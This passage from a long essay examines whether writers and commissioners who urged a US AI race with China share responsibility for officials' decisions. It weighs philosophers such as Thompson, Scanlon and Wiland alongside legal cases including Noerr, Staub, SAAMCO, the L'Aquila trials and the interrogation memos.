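The claim about cause is that the official's decision produced the outcome and the advice did not. In *Designing Responsibility*, a later work on large organisations, Thompson (2017) holds people morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many people can be causes of the same outcome. Calling one of them "the cause" is a further judgement that depends partly on what we expected of each person, a point Thompson takes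 from Joel Feinberg. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, we may fairly call him one of its most important causes. So someone who says that a president's order caused an AI accident has singled out one cause without showing that the advice was not another.

An adviser may also plead that somebody else would have given the same advice. Thompson replies that if this excuse worked for one person, it would work for each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore relaxes the but-for test, much as Hart and Honoré did. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, anonymous student notes on his 1980 article about public officials, he found the plea more acceptable in the case of Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out a replacement who would have done worse. An author might similarly say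 that he argued for a race with safety tests because the likely alternative was a race without them. That is a justification, though, and he would need evidence that the alternative was likely.

Advice that nobody heeded creates no responsibility for the decision, so the claim about cause is right to that extent. According to the student notes, Thompson thought that a political adviser is not automatically excused because someone else later made the decision, and that the adviser's culpability depends on how much influence he had. Describing the outcome narrowly, as Thompson recommends for oil spills, also makes causation clearer. Nobody could show that one author caused the AI race. It would be easier to show that the members of the USCC, the commission that proposed an AGI programme, helped cause a Pentagon decision to give AI orders its highest priority, if the Pentagon made that decision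 in response to their recommendation.

The claim about intention is that advisers do not answer for harm they did not intend. Race authors do not want accidents, so this would excuse nearly all of them. But it would also excuse careless advisers, and we do not ordinarily excuse carelessness because the person meant well. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, an executive who did not foresee the exact mistake is still at fault if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. His example is a drilling company whose staff have strong incentives to finish as fast as possible, which makes them more likely to compromise on safety.

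An author who urges the government to pay laboratories to hurry could be expected to know the same thing about hurrying, even if he cannot say which test a laboratory will skip. Thompson had in mind executives who can order precautions. An author can only recommend them, but it takes no more than a paragraph to recommend that the money depend on passing safety tests. Intention still affects blame, and an author who failed to think about accidents deserves much less of it than one who hoped for them.

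The claim about role is that advisers answer only for their advice and officials only for their decisions. City Ethics' *Legal Advice and Government Accountability* discusses a 1992 book by Elizabeth Wolgast, who complained that lawyers and government officials too often hide behind their roles. A lawyer says he is only representing his client, and an official says she is only carrying out policy. If this were enough to excuse them, an organisation could make a harm nobody's fault by dividing the work finely enough. But roles do affect what we can fairly expect. If a minister asks a government lawyer whether an export rule is legal, the lawyer need not also say whether it is wise.

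Thompson confined his argument to official advisers because he suspected that a general theory would have to be pieced together from studies of particular kinds of adviser. An official adviser usually knows the person he is advising, may see secret information, and can correct a misunderstanding before it does damage. The official he advises hired him partly so that she wouldn't have to check everything herself. An essayist has no such access, and officials have less reason to take his word. His rivals can also attack the essay in public, which they cannot do to a confidential memo. These differences make the essayist less responsible than an official adviser who says the same thing.

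On the other hand, an essayist is less able than a staff adviser to use his role as an excuse. The adviser can say that his minister asked for three options and he supplied them. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on his own account, and he chose which question to address as well as how to answer it.

### Reasons and opportunities

An essayist gives officials only reasons, which they are free to reject, but this may tie him more closely to their decisions than supplying the money or the machines would. *Causation in the Law* ties a wrongdoer more closely to acts he gave others a reason for than to acts he merely made possible, and adds that this is surely not a causal distinction. An opportunity can be just as necessary to the result as a reason, so if reasons create a closer tie, something other than causation must explain it.

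An essayist who argued for a crash programme contributed to it differently from the company that sold it processors. The programme could not have existed without processors, so the company is at least as much a factual cause of an accident as the essayist is. The same processors would have served a weather forecaster just as well, and the company need not have cared who bought them, but the essay argued for this particular use. The officials who ordered the programme have made the author's aim part of their own, so they may repeat the essay's argument when they explain their decision, while they need never mention the chip supplier.

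Hart and Honoré treated this as a distinct relation between people, which they called inducing. The second person must know and understand what the first said or did, treat it as at least part of his reason for acting, and form his intention only afterwards. In the standard case, the first person also wants him to act. None of this is necessary when someone only provides an opportunity. For example, a decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked gives a thief an opportunity even if the thief has never heard of him.

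The timing condition excludes some authors. President Biden had approved the chip controls by early 2022, so an essay published that summer could not have induced him to approve them, even if it closely matched the rule issued in October.

Hart and Honoré said that a person acts in consequence of honest advice, but not that the advice causes the act. In "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1970), Feinberg argued against them that one person can cause another's fully voluntary act. By his tests of predictability and strength of stimulus, the contrast between giving someone a reason and giving them an opportunity matters less. A professional thief may need only an unlocked door, while a sceptical senator may remain unmoved by a good argument for a year. An author who wins her over after dozens of meetings has contributed more to her vote than he would have to the vote of an enthusiast who needed only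 to skim the summary.

Honest authors have a further reply, based on the difference between advice and commands. A command creates a new reason to act, while advice, as Wiland explains in *Moral advice and joint agency*, usually points to a reason that the adviser thinks already exists. If China really was close to building AGI, any reason this gave American officials to act existed before anyone wrote an essay about it. The author drew their attention to that reason. An author who exaggerated China's progress can't make this reply, because the reason he pointed to didn't exist.

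### Acting together and acting on someone's behalf

Wiland thinks an adviser can be even more closely connected to a decision, because adviser and advisee sometimes act together. In his main example, you are riding on a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you turn it, in which case it will kill one. You know all the facts but cannot decide. Sophie, who is sitting next to you with injured arms, firmly advises you to turn it, and you do because you trust her. Although only you moved your arm, Wiland thinks the two of you saved the five together, and that it would be natural for them to thank you both. He compares Sophie to the conductor of an orchestra, who makes no sound but is still part of the performance.

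Wiland wanted to show that people who act on moral advice can deserve full credit for doing right, but his argument also applies to blame. He points out that under US federal law, anyone who "counsels" an offence is punishable as a principal, just like anyone who commands or commits it. In Roman law, a person who persuaded slaves to run away to a better master was liable for theft. He thinks the best explanation of these laws is that the adviser and the offender acted together. This also explains why people are often reluctant to give advice, since an adviser whose mistaken advice is taken is "on the hook for what has been done".

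These laws punish advice to commit crimes, and an official who funds an AI programme commits none. Wiland also limits his conclusion in ways that leave out most essayists. He considers only cases in which the advisee acts soon after receiving the advice and the adviser remains available to help further. He sets aside the case of a grandfather who tells a boy never to retire at 65 and dies long before the boy reaches that age. The advisee must also be undecided and ready to trust the adviser, and the adviser must invite her to rely on him. If he instead takes her through the arguments until she sees for herself what to do, Wiland does not count that as advice in the full sense.

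By this account, the better an essayist argues, the less he and the official act together. A senator who reads 100 pages, checks the sources and comes to agree has made the reasons her own, whereas one who votes for a programme because 12 commissioners unanimously recommended it is trusting their advice. The commissioners also invited that trust, since their job was to recommend what Congress should do. Some commissions remain available to help, such as the USCC, which reports every year. The NSCAI closed in 2021, so it could not guide officials who took up its proposals later.

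David Atenasio would require authorisation, not just trust. In *Co-responsibility for Individualists* (2018), he imagines four bank robbers, one of whom shoots a guard as part of a plan that all four knew about. The getaway driver might be merely complicit, and so at fault only for helping, or co-responsible, and so at fault for the murder itself, as if he were in some way its author. Atenasio argues that the driver is co-responsible only if he authorised the gunman to act on his behalf, either expressly or by joining a common plan and contributing enough to it, and that intending to take part is not enough. He compares authorisation to other agreements that change people's rights and duties.

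A senator acts for the people who elected her, not on the authority of an essayist, who can neither give her powers nor take them away. Congress, however, did authorise the NSCAI, which it appointed to investigate and report on its behalf. Under Atenasio's theory, Congress would therefore answer for the commission's work more readily than the commissioners would answer for an act of Congress. But Garcia-Godinez argues that someone who appoints a proxy is not automatically responsible for everything the proxy does on his behalf, and that his responsibility depends on the powers he granted.

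Atenasio's view implies that most AI race authors could be complicit at worst, and only if the officials did wrong. An author who planned a bill with a senator's staff, wrote part of it and agreed to promote it in the press might be an exception, since he would have joined a common plan.

Blomberg, who blames Stringer for a killing that Omar freely chose, thinks neither joint action nor authorisation is necessary for responsibility. He traces his disagreement with Wiland to an assumption that people can be responsible only for what they do, alone or with others. He thinks who did something and who is responsible for it are separate questions. If he is right, Wiland and Atenasio each describe one way an adviser can become responsible for a decision, and an author who meets neither set of conditions may still be responsible in another way. But without joint action or authorisation, the only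 fault a critic can point to in an author who wanted nothing worse than a stronger America is carelessness.

### Scanlon on persuasion

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended persuasion in a way that seems to protect even careless authors. In his 1972 article "A Theory of Freedom of Expression", he proposed the Millian Principle, named after John Stuart Mill. Under this principle, two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on speech. The first is coming to believe something false because of what a speaker said, and the second is the harm done by people's acts when a speaker led them to think those acts were worthwhile.

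Scanlon argued that the state has no authority to shield people from arguments to keep them from being convinced. He reasoned that people who see themselves as equal, autonomous and rational could not accept a government that did this, because they insist on deciding for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. He added that someone who acts on a speaker's argument has judged it a good enough reason to act, so the speaker's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgment".

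Scanlon did not extend this protection to speech that provides the means to do harm. His example was a misanthropic inventor who finds a way to make nerve gas from household materials and wants to hand out the recipe. The state may stop him, because the recipe helps people do what they already wanted to do. Scanlon thus protects people who supply reasons but not those who supply means, whereas *Causation in the Law* suggests that giving people reasons ties someone more closely to what they do. Both views can be right, because Scanlon was asking what a government may suppress. A government may be wrong to suppress an essay even if the essayist is more closely tied to what readers do than the company that sold them computers.

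Scanlon later concluded, in "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1979), that the principle was too sweeping. For example, few people object to laws against deceptive advertising, but the principle seemed to rule them out. He thought he had gone wrong by treating autonomy as an absolute barrier to regulation. An audience's interest in making up its own mind is important, but it has to be weighed against other interests. It can even be a reason for regulation, because people need decent information to make up their minds well.

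Even the original principle would not show that authors are free of blame, because it limits what the state may do. A critic who blames an essayist is using the same freedom to persuade, and does not prevent anyone from reading the essay. People often have a right to publish what they ought not to publish. For example, a columnist may be legally free to mock a grieving family, and we can defend that freedom while thinking badly of the columnist.

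Scanlon's remark that the agent's judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution goes further. If it were true of responsibility in general, it would remove the speaker's blame as well as the case for censorship. But that general claim is the autonomy doctrine, which needs its own defence. Someone can accept Scanlon's limits on government without accepting the doctrine.

Free speech gives us one good reason to be careful with blame, because blame can silence people too. Mill worried about the moral coercion of public opinion as well as legal penalties. If critics held every policy writer responsible for whatever officials did next, cautious people would stop writing about China. Some of those who write about the dangers of AI would stop too, since their warnings that AGI could be enormously powerful may also have encouraged governments to want it. This is a reason to forgive honest mistakes,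 but a much weaker reason to forgive an author who invented his evidence, because we lose little if he stops writing.

Mill thought that a speaker's circumstances could change what he should answer for. In *On Liberty* he wrote that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a man might deserve punishment for delivering the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. The difference is that the man knows the mob is about to act on his words.

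### From the public essay to the government office

AI race advocates have also made similar arguments from very different positions. The table ranks those positions by how closely they were connected to a decision, from loosest to closest, assuming the advocates were equally careful.

| Role | What connects the author to the decision | What stands between them |
|---|---|---|
| Public essay | He chose the question and argued for an answer | Nobody asked him, and officials must find the essay and be convinced |
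| Commissioned report | He knows who wants the answer and why | The client set the question and may shelve the report |
| Testimony | He addresses the people who will vote and can answer their questions | Other witnesses may contradict him |
| Drafted bill text | He chose words that may become binding | Legislators must introduce, amend and pass the bill |
| Seat on a commission | He has a public mandate and votes on official advice | Congress or an agency must still act |
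| Government office | He helps to make the decision | Perhaps nobody |

An analyst who writes a commissioned report may say that the client asked how to win the race, not whether to enter it. This claim about role has some force. But Thompson notes that when officials protest that they had no choice, they usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still decides which to do. The analyst has more options than the captain, because he can say in the report that the question assumes racing is worthwhile, or he can turn down the work.

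Senators can ask a witness at a hearing what might go wrong. If he knows that experts have warned about accidents and leaves this out of his answer, he has misled the senator who asked. An essayist who leaves it out has also done something wrong, but he has not refused anyone an answer. However, witnesses often share their influence with dozens of others.

Someone who drafts a bill does part of the legislators' work for them. The law protects much of this activity as lobbying, but the drafter may still have been careless. Busy staff may copy a clause without working out its effects, while the drafter has thought about every word. If a clause exempts government AI projects from safety review and Congress passes it unchanged, the drafter can hardly say that he supplied only a general argument. He is less responsible if the staff rewrote it.

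The ranking puts a commissioner above a drafter because the commissioner has accepted a public duty, and because Congress has more reason to rely on a body it created than on text from an interested party. But a lobbyist whose clause becomes law has more effect than a commissioner whose report nobody reads, and may have more to answer for. The NSCAI's commissioners did both jobs, attaching draft legislative language to their report.

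Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that the members of bodies that investigate government failures should be individually accountable. His reasons also apply to the NSCAI and the USCC, although they advised on future policy and he was writing about inquiries into past disasters. If we blame only the commission as a whole, we must treat all its members alike, even though one may have written the recommendation and another may have opposed it. Members also vote as individuals, and any of the USCC's commissioners could have voted against its report.

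Thompson wants such bodies to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he acknowledges that these aims conflict, because people often learn how an organisation works from friends inside it. Some NSCAI members came from the technology industry. Their knowledge of it made their advice more useful, but also gave others reason to ask whether they were too close to it. A commissioner who stood to gain from a recommendation would have had a particular duty to disclose that interest and look hard for objections to the recommendation.

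An author who takes a government office with power over the policy, as several advocates of chip controls did, can't blame an intervening decision if he gives the order himself. A *novus actus interveniens* requires a later free act by somebody else. The author who gives the order answers for it directly, so critics don't need to trace it back to his essay. He also loses the outsider's excuse of not knowing what the government knew.

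Few officials decide alone, though. An aide who proposes a policy for the president to approve is also an adviser of the kind Thompson had in mind, and the president is a different person who acts later. How far the aide can use that as a defense depends on what the president did. A president who studied the plan and changed it made his own decision, but if he signed what his staff had agreed among themselves, the aide's part was much closer to a decision than to advice. Aides who worked out the plan with the president may also have been acting in concert with him, which would put them outside Hart and Honoré's rule.

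Other people, such as a laboratory's managers, may still make decisions between the policy and the accident. But those decisions come after the work of every official who helped make the policy, so an author who was one of those officials is no further from the accident than his colleagues are.

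## How have courts and inquiries treated people whose advice others acted on?

Courts and disciplinary officials have had to judge lobbyists who got the law they wanted, supervisors whose reports cost an employee his job, and valuers whose figures persuaded a bank to lend. They have also judged experts who calmed a town before an earthquake and lawyers who told interrogators what they could legally do. Some were not held responsible because a judge doubted that their words had caused the harm. Others were not held responsible for reasons unrelated to cause, such as the public's need to petition its government. An AI race advocate who relies on a ruling of the second kind may still have helped to cause the result.

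### Lobbyists and the laws they obtain

The dispute closest to a race author's situation was between railroads and truckers. Around 1950, railroads in the eastern United States were losing long-distance freight to truckers. Twenty-four of the railroads and an association of their presidents hired a public relations firm to campaign for tighter state laws on heavy trucks. The firm passed off much of its material as the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups. When the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads, 41 truck operators and their trade association sued under the Sherman Act, the federal law against monopolies and restraints of trade.

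The truckers won at trial and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Justice Black reasoned that a restraint of trade does not violate the Sherman Act if it results from valid government action, because the legislature or the executive is responsible for deciding whether to pass or enforce a law. Black did not deny that the campaign had led to the veto, although his reasoning sounds like the autonomy doctrine, with the governor replacing the railroads as the person responsible. The parties had agreed that the truck operators' only damages were business lost through the veto, and Black remarked that, if the truckers' version was right, the railroads' effort had been "highly successful".

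His main reasons were political. Representatives act on behalf of the people, so people must be free to tell them what they want. He doubted that Congress had meant to regulate political activity through a law about business, and thought that reading the act this way would raise constitutional questions about the right of petition. He also pointed out that people who hope to profit from a law probably provide much of the information on which governments act. So it made no difference that the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors. Their deception made no difference under the act either, although Black called it reprehensible. (The truckers had used the same trick.)

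The trial judge had awarded the individual operators only nominal damages, because their losses came from a valid veto, but he gave their trade association substantial damages and banned the railroads' campaign. In effect, he held that the governor's decision relieved the railroads of liability for the veto's results, but that their campaign was still unlawful. A critic might take the same view of an essayist who misled officials. The Supreme Court rejected this compromise because it thought the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign.

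Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Mine Workers v. Pennington*. The miners' union and the large coal companies had approached the secretary of labor, who set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to the government. Phillips, a small operator, claimed this lobbying was part of a conspiracy to drive companies like it out of business. The justices held that joint efforts to influence officials are lawful under the act even when they are part of a wider scheme that violates it. Phillips therefore could not recover damages for the decision of the secretary, a public official whom nobody had accused of joining the conspiracy.

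In a footnote, the justices contrasted this with an earlier case about a wartime purchasing agent appointed by the Canadian government. The agent was a subsidiary of an American company and had acted on its parent's orders, so a court could count the harm it did. In both cases the justices asked whether the person who made the decision was a public official and whether he was part of the scheme, not whether he was fully informed.

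Black made an exception to this protection for a campaign that is a "mere sham", one that pretends to seek government action but is really an attempt to interfere directly with a competitor's business. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed a claim against trucking companies that had jointly opposed their rivals' applications for operating rights. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the court decided that the right of petition did not necessarily protect companies that acted together to keep others from using courts and agencies freely. The court added that misrepresentations tolerated in politics have no immunity in proceedings where a court or agency decides a case.

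*Noerr* closely fits the case of a technology company that invokes China to obtain a favourable law. Competitors damaged by the law will have trouble suing the company under the Sherman Act, even if it knowingly exaggerated the Chinese threat. But the ruling does not protect the company's reputation for honesty. Black said that the railroads' methods fell far below accepted ethical standards, so his opinion is poor evidence that they had done nothing wrong.

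### A biased report and an honest decision

American employment law treats the later decision-maker very differently. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician who served in the Army Reserve, which required one weekend a month and two to three weeks of full-time training a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented this and asked a colleague to help her get rid of him. Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called his service a waste of taxpayers' money.

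In January 2004 Mulally gave Staub a written warning for breaking a rule that Staub said did not exist. That April, Korenchuk reported that Staub had disobeyed the warning by leaving his desk without telling a supervisor. Linda Buck, the vice president in charge of personnel, read his file and fired him. Nobody suggested that Buck was hostile to reservists. But when Staub complained that Mulally had made up the original charge, Buck did not raise it with Mulally.

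Staub sued the hospital under a federal law that protects service members from discrimination at work, and a jury awarded him $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because it thought the hospital could be liable only if Buck had relied blindly on what the supervisors told her, and she had looked beyond it. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse that decision.

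Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, held that a person's act can still be a proximate cause when a later decision-maker uses her own judgement. Buck's judgement was also a proximate cause, he said, but many injuries have more than one. Under his test, a later cause replaces an earlier one only if it has an independent origin and was unforeseeable. Buck's decision met neither condition, since it drew on the supervisors' reports and was the result they had wanted. On this point, the ruling is almost the reverse of *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, where an informed adult's free choice was enough to clear the supplier.

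The hospital argued that an independent investigation should at least break the chain of causation. Scalia rejected that rule. If the investigation had led Buck to fire Staub for reasons unrelated to the biased report, the hospital would not have been liable. But the report could still be a cause if she considered it without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it.

The same test could help a critic judge whether an author's false claim contributed to a policy. Suppose an essayist invents a figure for China's chip production, and a commission quotes it after holding six hearings. The hearings clear him if the commissioners found enough reliable evidence to justify the same recommendation without his figure, but not if they still relied on it.

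Scalia also limited the rule in a way that favours authors. He rejected Staub's argument that writing biased reports was enough, and held that the supervisors must have intended his dismissal. In this area of law, intent includes being substantially certain that a result will follow, but not merely being able to foresee it. Authors usually intend officials to adopt their proposals. But Buck's decision to fire Staub was itself the injury, whereas funding a crash programme injures nobody until something else goes wrong.

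Justices Alito and Thomas reached the same result for a narrower reason. They would have held the hospital liable only if Buck had effectively delegated part of her decision to the supervisors, and they thought she had done so by accepting Korenchuk's accusation at face value. Alito pointed out that a judge does not delegate power to a witness by believing the witness. Scalia replied that a witness takes no part in the events on trial, whereas Buck and the supervisors were all agents of the hospital and used authority it had given them.

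An outside essayist is closer to Alito's witness than to Mulally, because he holds no authority from Congress. The justices left open whether even a biased co-worker's report would have made the hospital liable. A commissioner whom Congress appointed to advise it is more like a supervisor. But Staub sued the hospital, not Mulally, so the closest equivalent would be a claim against the government that used the commissioner's report.

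### The valuer and the mountaineer

In English negligence law, an adviser who clearly caused a loss may still not have to pay for all of it. The House of Lords' decision in *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996) (*SAAMCO*) concerned three lenders who had relied on careless property valuations. None of them would have lent if the valuer had given the true figure. Property prices then fell, which greatly increased the lenders' losses. The Court of Appeal had made the valuers pay for the fall as well as for their own mistakes.

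The House of Lords thought this was unfair. Lord Hoffmann explained that a valuation was only part of what a lender based its decision on. The valuer would not normally know how reliable the borrower was, how much money the lender had available or how attractive the interest rate was. The valuer had estimated what a property was worth on a particular day, and had not undertaken to predict the market.

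Lord Hoffmann illustrated the point with an example that appears in the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). A doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit for a difficult climb. The mountaineer would have stayed at home if he had known the truth. He goes, and suffers an injury that is a foreseeable result of climbing but has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor is not liable for the injury, because it would have happened even if the doctor's advice had been correct.

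The arithmetic for a loan is similar. Suppose a valuer says a building is worth £10 million when it is worth £8 million. A bank lends £9 million on it, the borrower defaults, and the building sells for £5 million after the market falls. Ignoring interest, the bank has lost £4 million, and it would have lost nothing if the valuer had been accurate. But the valuer owes only £2 million, the amount by which he overstated the building's value. If he had overstated it by £4 million or more, he could have owed the whole loss.

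Lord Hoffmann distinguished between supplying information for another person's decision and advising them what to do. An adviser who recommends a course of action must take reasonable care to consider all its potential consequences. If he is careless, he is responsible for all the foreseeable loss from following his advice.

The *Grant Thornton* case tested this contrast. A building society, a mutual lender, wanted to combine long-term mortgages with interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange streams of interest payments. In 2006 its accountants wrongly told it that it could use hedge accounting, a method that would make its accounts look less volatile and so reduce the capital its regulator required. After the mistake came to light, the society closed the swaps in 2013 at a cost of £32.7 million, or about £26.7 million after subtracting its gains on the mortgages.

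The society's managers had decided for themselves that the swaps made commercial sense, without asking the accountants about that. The accountants had therefore contributed only part of the material for the decision, like the valuers in *SAAMCO*. All seven judges nevertheless held the accountants liable for the loss. The accountants had known that the society wanted their accounting advice to find out whether it could afford the business, and the loss came from the risk that it could not. But the society had used the swaps too ambitiously, so it recovered only half the loss, about £13.4 million.

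The judges disagreed about whether this was a question of cause. Lord Leggatt thought it was, as long as the court asks about the right cause. The doctor's advice helped cause the mountaineer's injury, but the knee condition that made the advice wrong did not. The majority thought causation distracted from the main issue, which was the purpose of the advice and the danger it was meant to guard against. They set out six questions for a court to ask in a negligence claim. The second is the scope of the adviser's duty, and *novus actus interveniens* (whether a later act broke the chain of causation) comes under the sixth. A court can therefore reject a claim against an adviser without deciding whether the client's choice broke the chain.

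Suppose an author carelessly reports that China is two years from AGI. Officials launch a crash programme because of the report, and a laboratory that is rushing has a fatal accident. By Lord Hoffmann's reasoning in *SAAMCO*, the author, like the doctor, would not be responsible for the accident, because it would have happened even if the estimate had been true. It was an ordinary hazard of a crash programme. An author who recommended the programme itself should have considered such hazards, and would bear more responsibility if he ignored them.

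This lets the first author off too lightly. If China had been as close as he estimated, the risk of an accident might have been worth taking, so his estimate made a bad gamble look like a good one. Helping officials weigh that gamble may have been its whole purpose. A defender could reply that the banks also used their valuations to decide whether to lend, and still had to bear the fall in the market. But the banks chose to take that risk in return for interest, while the people killed in the accident had no say in theirs. *SAAMCO* divides a loss between an adviser and his client, so it is a poor guide to what either of them owes to anyone else.

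An essayist also has no client. Lord Hoffmann recalled an earlier case in which auditors had been careless with a company's accounts but were not liable to an outsider who relied on the accounts in a takeover bid, because the auditors owed him no duty. An author who posts his work online could make the same argument against nearly all his readers, though a consultant hired by the Pentagon could not make it against the Pentagon.

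### Reassurance at L'Aquila

The residents of L'Aquila, in central Italy, were reassured about a danger to their own lives. Physics World reports that the city had been having regular small earthquakes for a couple of months before a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March 2009. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, called the Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, to meet in the city the next day. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

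Prosecutors charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Civil Protection, with negligently causing deaths and injuries. They alleged that incomplete and contradictory information had led people to stay indoors, though critics abroad sometimes described the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. One man who lost both parents said that they would have fled on other occasions. That night, according to IBTimes UK, they told themselves what the commission had said and stayed. In October 2012 a single judge convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested.

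*Terremoto dell'Aquila e responsabilità penale* (Galluccio, 2014) describes the link the trial judge relied on as psychological causation, in which one person's words influence another's decision. Proof of such a link is largely circumstantial, since the victims cannot be asked what they would otherwise have done. The judge drew on a social science theory about how a community's shared beliefs shape behaviour. According to *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), the Court of Appeal instead used rules of experience, which are generalisations about how people usually act.

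In 2014 the Court of Appeal acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports. Prosecutors had accused De Bernardinis of falsely reassuring the public with comments such as his claim that the tremors were helpfully releasing energy. His conviction means that the residents' decision to stay at home did not automatically relieve him of responsibility.

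According to INGV, the Italian earthquake institute, whose former head was one of the six scientists, the courts found that the scientists had committed no crime. The courts did not hold that De Bernardinis had taken over the scientists' responsibility, so the acquittal does not support the view that an official's decision clears his advisers. Bertolaso faced a separate trial over the meeting he had called, and AGI (2016) reported his acquittal.

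Civil courts then gave the residents' own choices more weight. In a 2022 case about a building that collapsed, a court held the victims 30 percent responsible because they had stayed asleep inside despite two tremors that night. ANSA (2022) reported that the builder bore 40 percent and two government ministries 15 percent each. The families of seven students who died lost a separate claim against the prime minister's office in 2022 and again on appeal in 2024. ANSA (2024) reported that the court ordered them to pay about €14,000 in legal costs.

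The judges said that the students had stayed indoors because of their own "incautious" choice. According to L'Indipendente (2024), the judges also did not believe that the students had stayed because Civil Protection reassured them. If the judges were right, the reassurance was not a factual cause of these deaths, so the students' choice had no causal chain to break, even though the case looks like the harshest application of the autonomy doctrine.

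A critic of an AI race advocate must likewise prove that particular officials would have chosen differently without the advocate. That should be easier than it was in L'Aquila, since officials leave drafts and minutes, and most of them are alive to answer questions. The comparison is weaker on trust, because frightened residents had little choice but to rely on experts the state had sent, whereas a senator who reads an essay can ask her own experts about it. But an advocate who told officials that hurried laboratories would be perfectly safe would be reassuring them much as De Bernardinis reassured the residents.

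### The interrogation memos

In August 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) needed legal approval to use waterboarding and other harsh methods on a captured terrorism suspect. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other agencies treat as binding, advised that the methods were legal. John Yoo was the main author of the office's memos, and Jay Bybee, who ran the office, signed them. Under one memo, physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The CIA used the methods, and in 2004 the department withdrew that memo.

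The department's ethics investigators, the Office of Professional Responsibility, concluded in their final report of July 2009 that both men had failed in their duty to give thorough, objective and candid legal advice. They found that Yoo had done so intentionally and Bybee recklessly, and they wanted to refer both to the bodies that license lawyers. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official at the department, overruled them. He agreed that the memos were seriously flawed and that both men had shown poor judgement. But he thought the investigators had not applied a clear and established standard, and he was not persuaded that Yoo had knowingly given advice he did not believe. He feared that Yoo's ideology had clouded his view of what he owed his client.

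The inquiry was about the quality and honesty of Yoo's advice, and its outcome did not depend on what the CIA did next. If Yoo had deliberately given dishonest advice, it would have been misconduct even if the CIA had never followed it. Margolis could also reach his conclusion without saying that the interrogators had made their own choice. The inquiry therefore supports neither side in the dispute over whether a later decision breaks the chain of causation.

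The memos did, however, protect the people who acted on them. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said that the department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within the legal advice they had been given. The lawyers could defend themselves by saying they had sincerely believed their advice. If a race policy caused a disaster, officials might similarly say they had followed a unanimous commission's advice, and the commissioners might say they had believed it. Each excuse may be reasonable by itself, but if we accept both, it is hard to say who should answer for the disaster.

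A lawsuit against Yoo did raise the question of whether his advice caused harm. José Padilla, an American whom the military had detained as an enemy combatant, claimed that Yoo's advice had led to his mistreatment. In 2009 a federal judge let the case proceed and wrote that government lawyers are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their conduct. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2012 because officials are immune from such claims unless the law they broke was clear at the time. The court did not have to find that the interrogators' choices broke the causal link between Yoo's advice and the mistreatment.

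As with Yoo, a critic can judge a race author's honesty and care on the day he finished writing. But Yoo had a client who was entitled to candid advice and needed his opinion before acting. An essayist has no licence to lose, and nobody needs his permission to act. Margolis's demand for a clear professional standard is also a poor test for essayists because they have no agreed professional code, though most people can still tell an honest argument from a dishonest one.

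### Cause and protection

None of these rulings supports a general rule that people bear no responsibility for a choice they prompted if someone else made it freely. When judges and officials excused an adviser, they usually had another reason.

| Ruling | Did the advice help cause the decision? | What settled whether the adviser answered for it |
|---|---|---|
| *Noerr* and *Pennington* | The justices did not need to deny it | The protection of political activity |
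| *Staub* | Yes, if the decision still rested on the biased report | The supervisors' intention and their position in the hospital |
| *SAAMCO* and *Grant Thornton* | Yes | The danger the advice was meant to guard against |
| L'Aquila | The courts reached different answers for different people | Evidence of fault, and of what made people stay indoors |
| Interrogation memos | The ethics reviewers did not have to decide | Whether the lawyers knowingly or recklessly broke a clear duty |

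The cases conflict most sharply over motive. A wish to destroy a competitor made no difference in *Noerr*, but a wish to get rid of an employee was essential in *Staub*. The settings may explain the difference. A governor expects lobbyists to be selfish, and the truckers were running their own campaign. Buck had no similar reason to suspect Mulally, and Staub could not answer a report he didn't know about. A race author's private briefing differs from his public essay in the same way, since opponents cannot answer a briefing they don't know about.

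The rulings also differ on foreseeable results. Scalia thought that a foreseeable decision could not replace the supervisors' reports as the cause, but Lord Hoffmann excused valuers from paying for a foreseeable fall in prices. Both can be right, because an adviser can be a cause of a harm that it was not his job to prevent. An AI race advocate's defenders would therefore do better to argue about what he undertook to advise on than to claim that the officials' choice erased his influence.

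Judges also disagreed about what to do when the person who acted on the advice was at fault. The building society's own mistake halved its damages, and the victims in the collapsed building lost 30 percent of theirs, but the students' families received nothing. Blomberg argues that blame, unlike damages, does not have to add up to a fixed total. The society's carelessness reduced what the accountants had to pay, but it did not make their advice any less careless.

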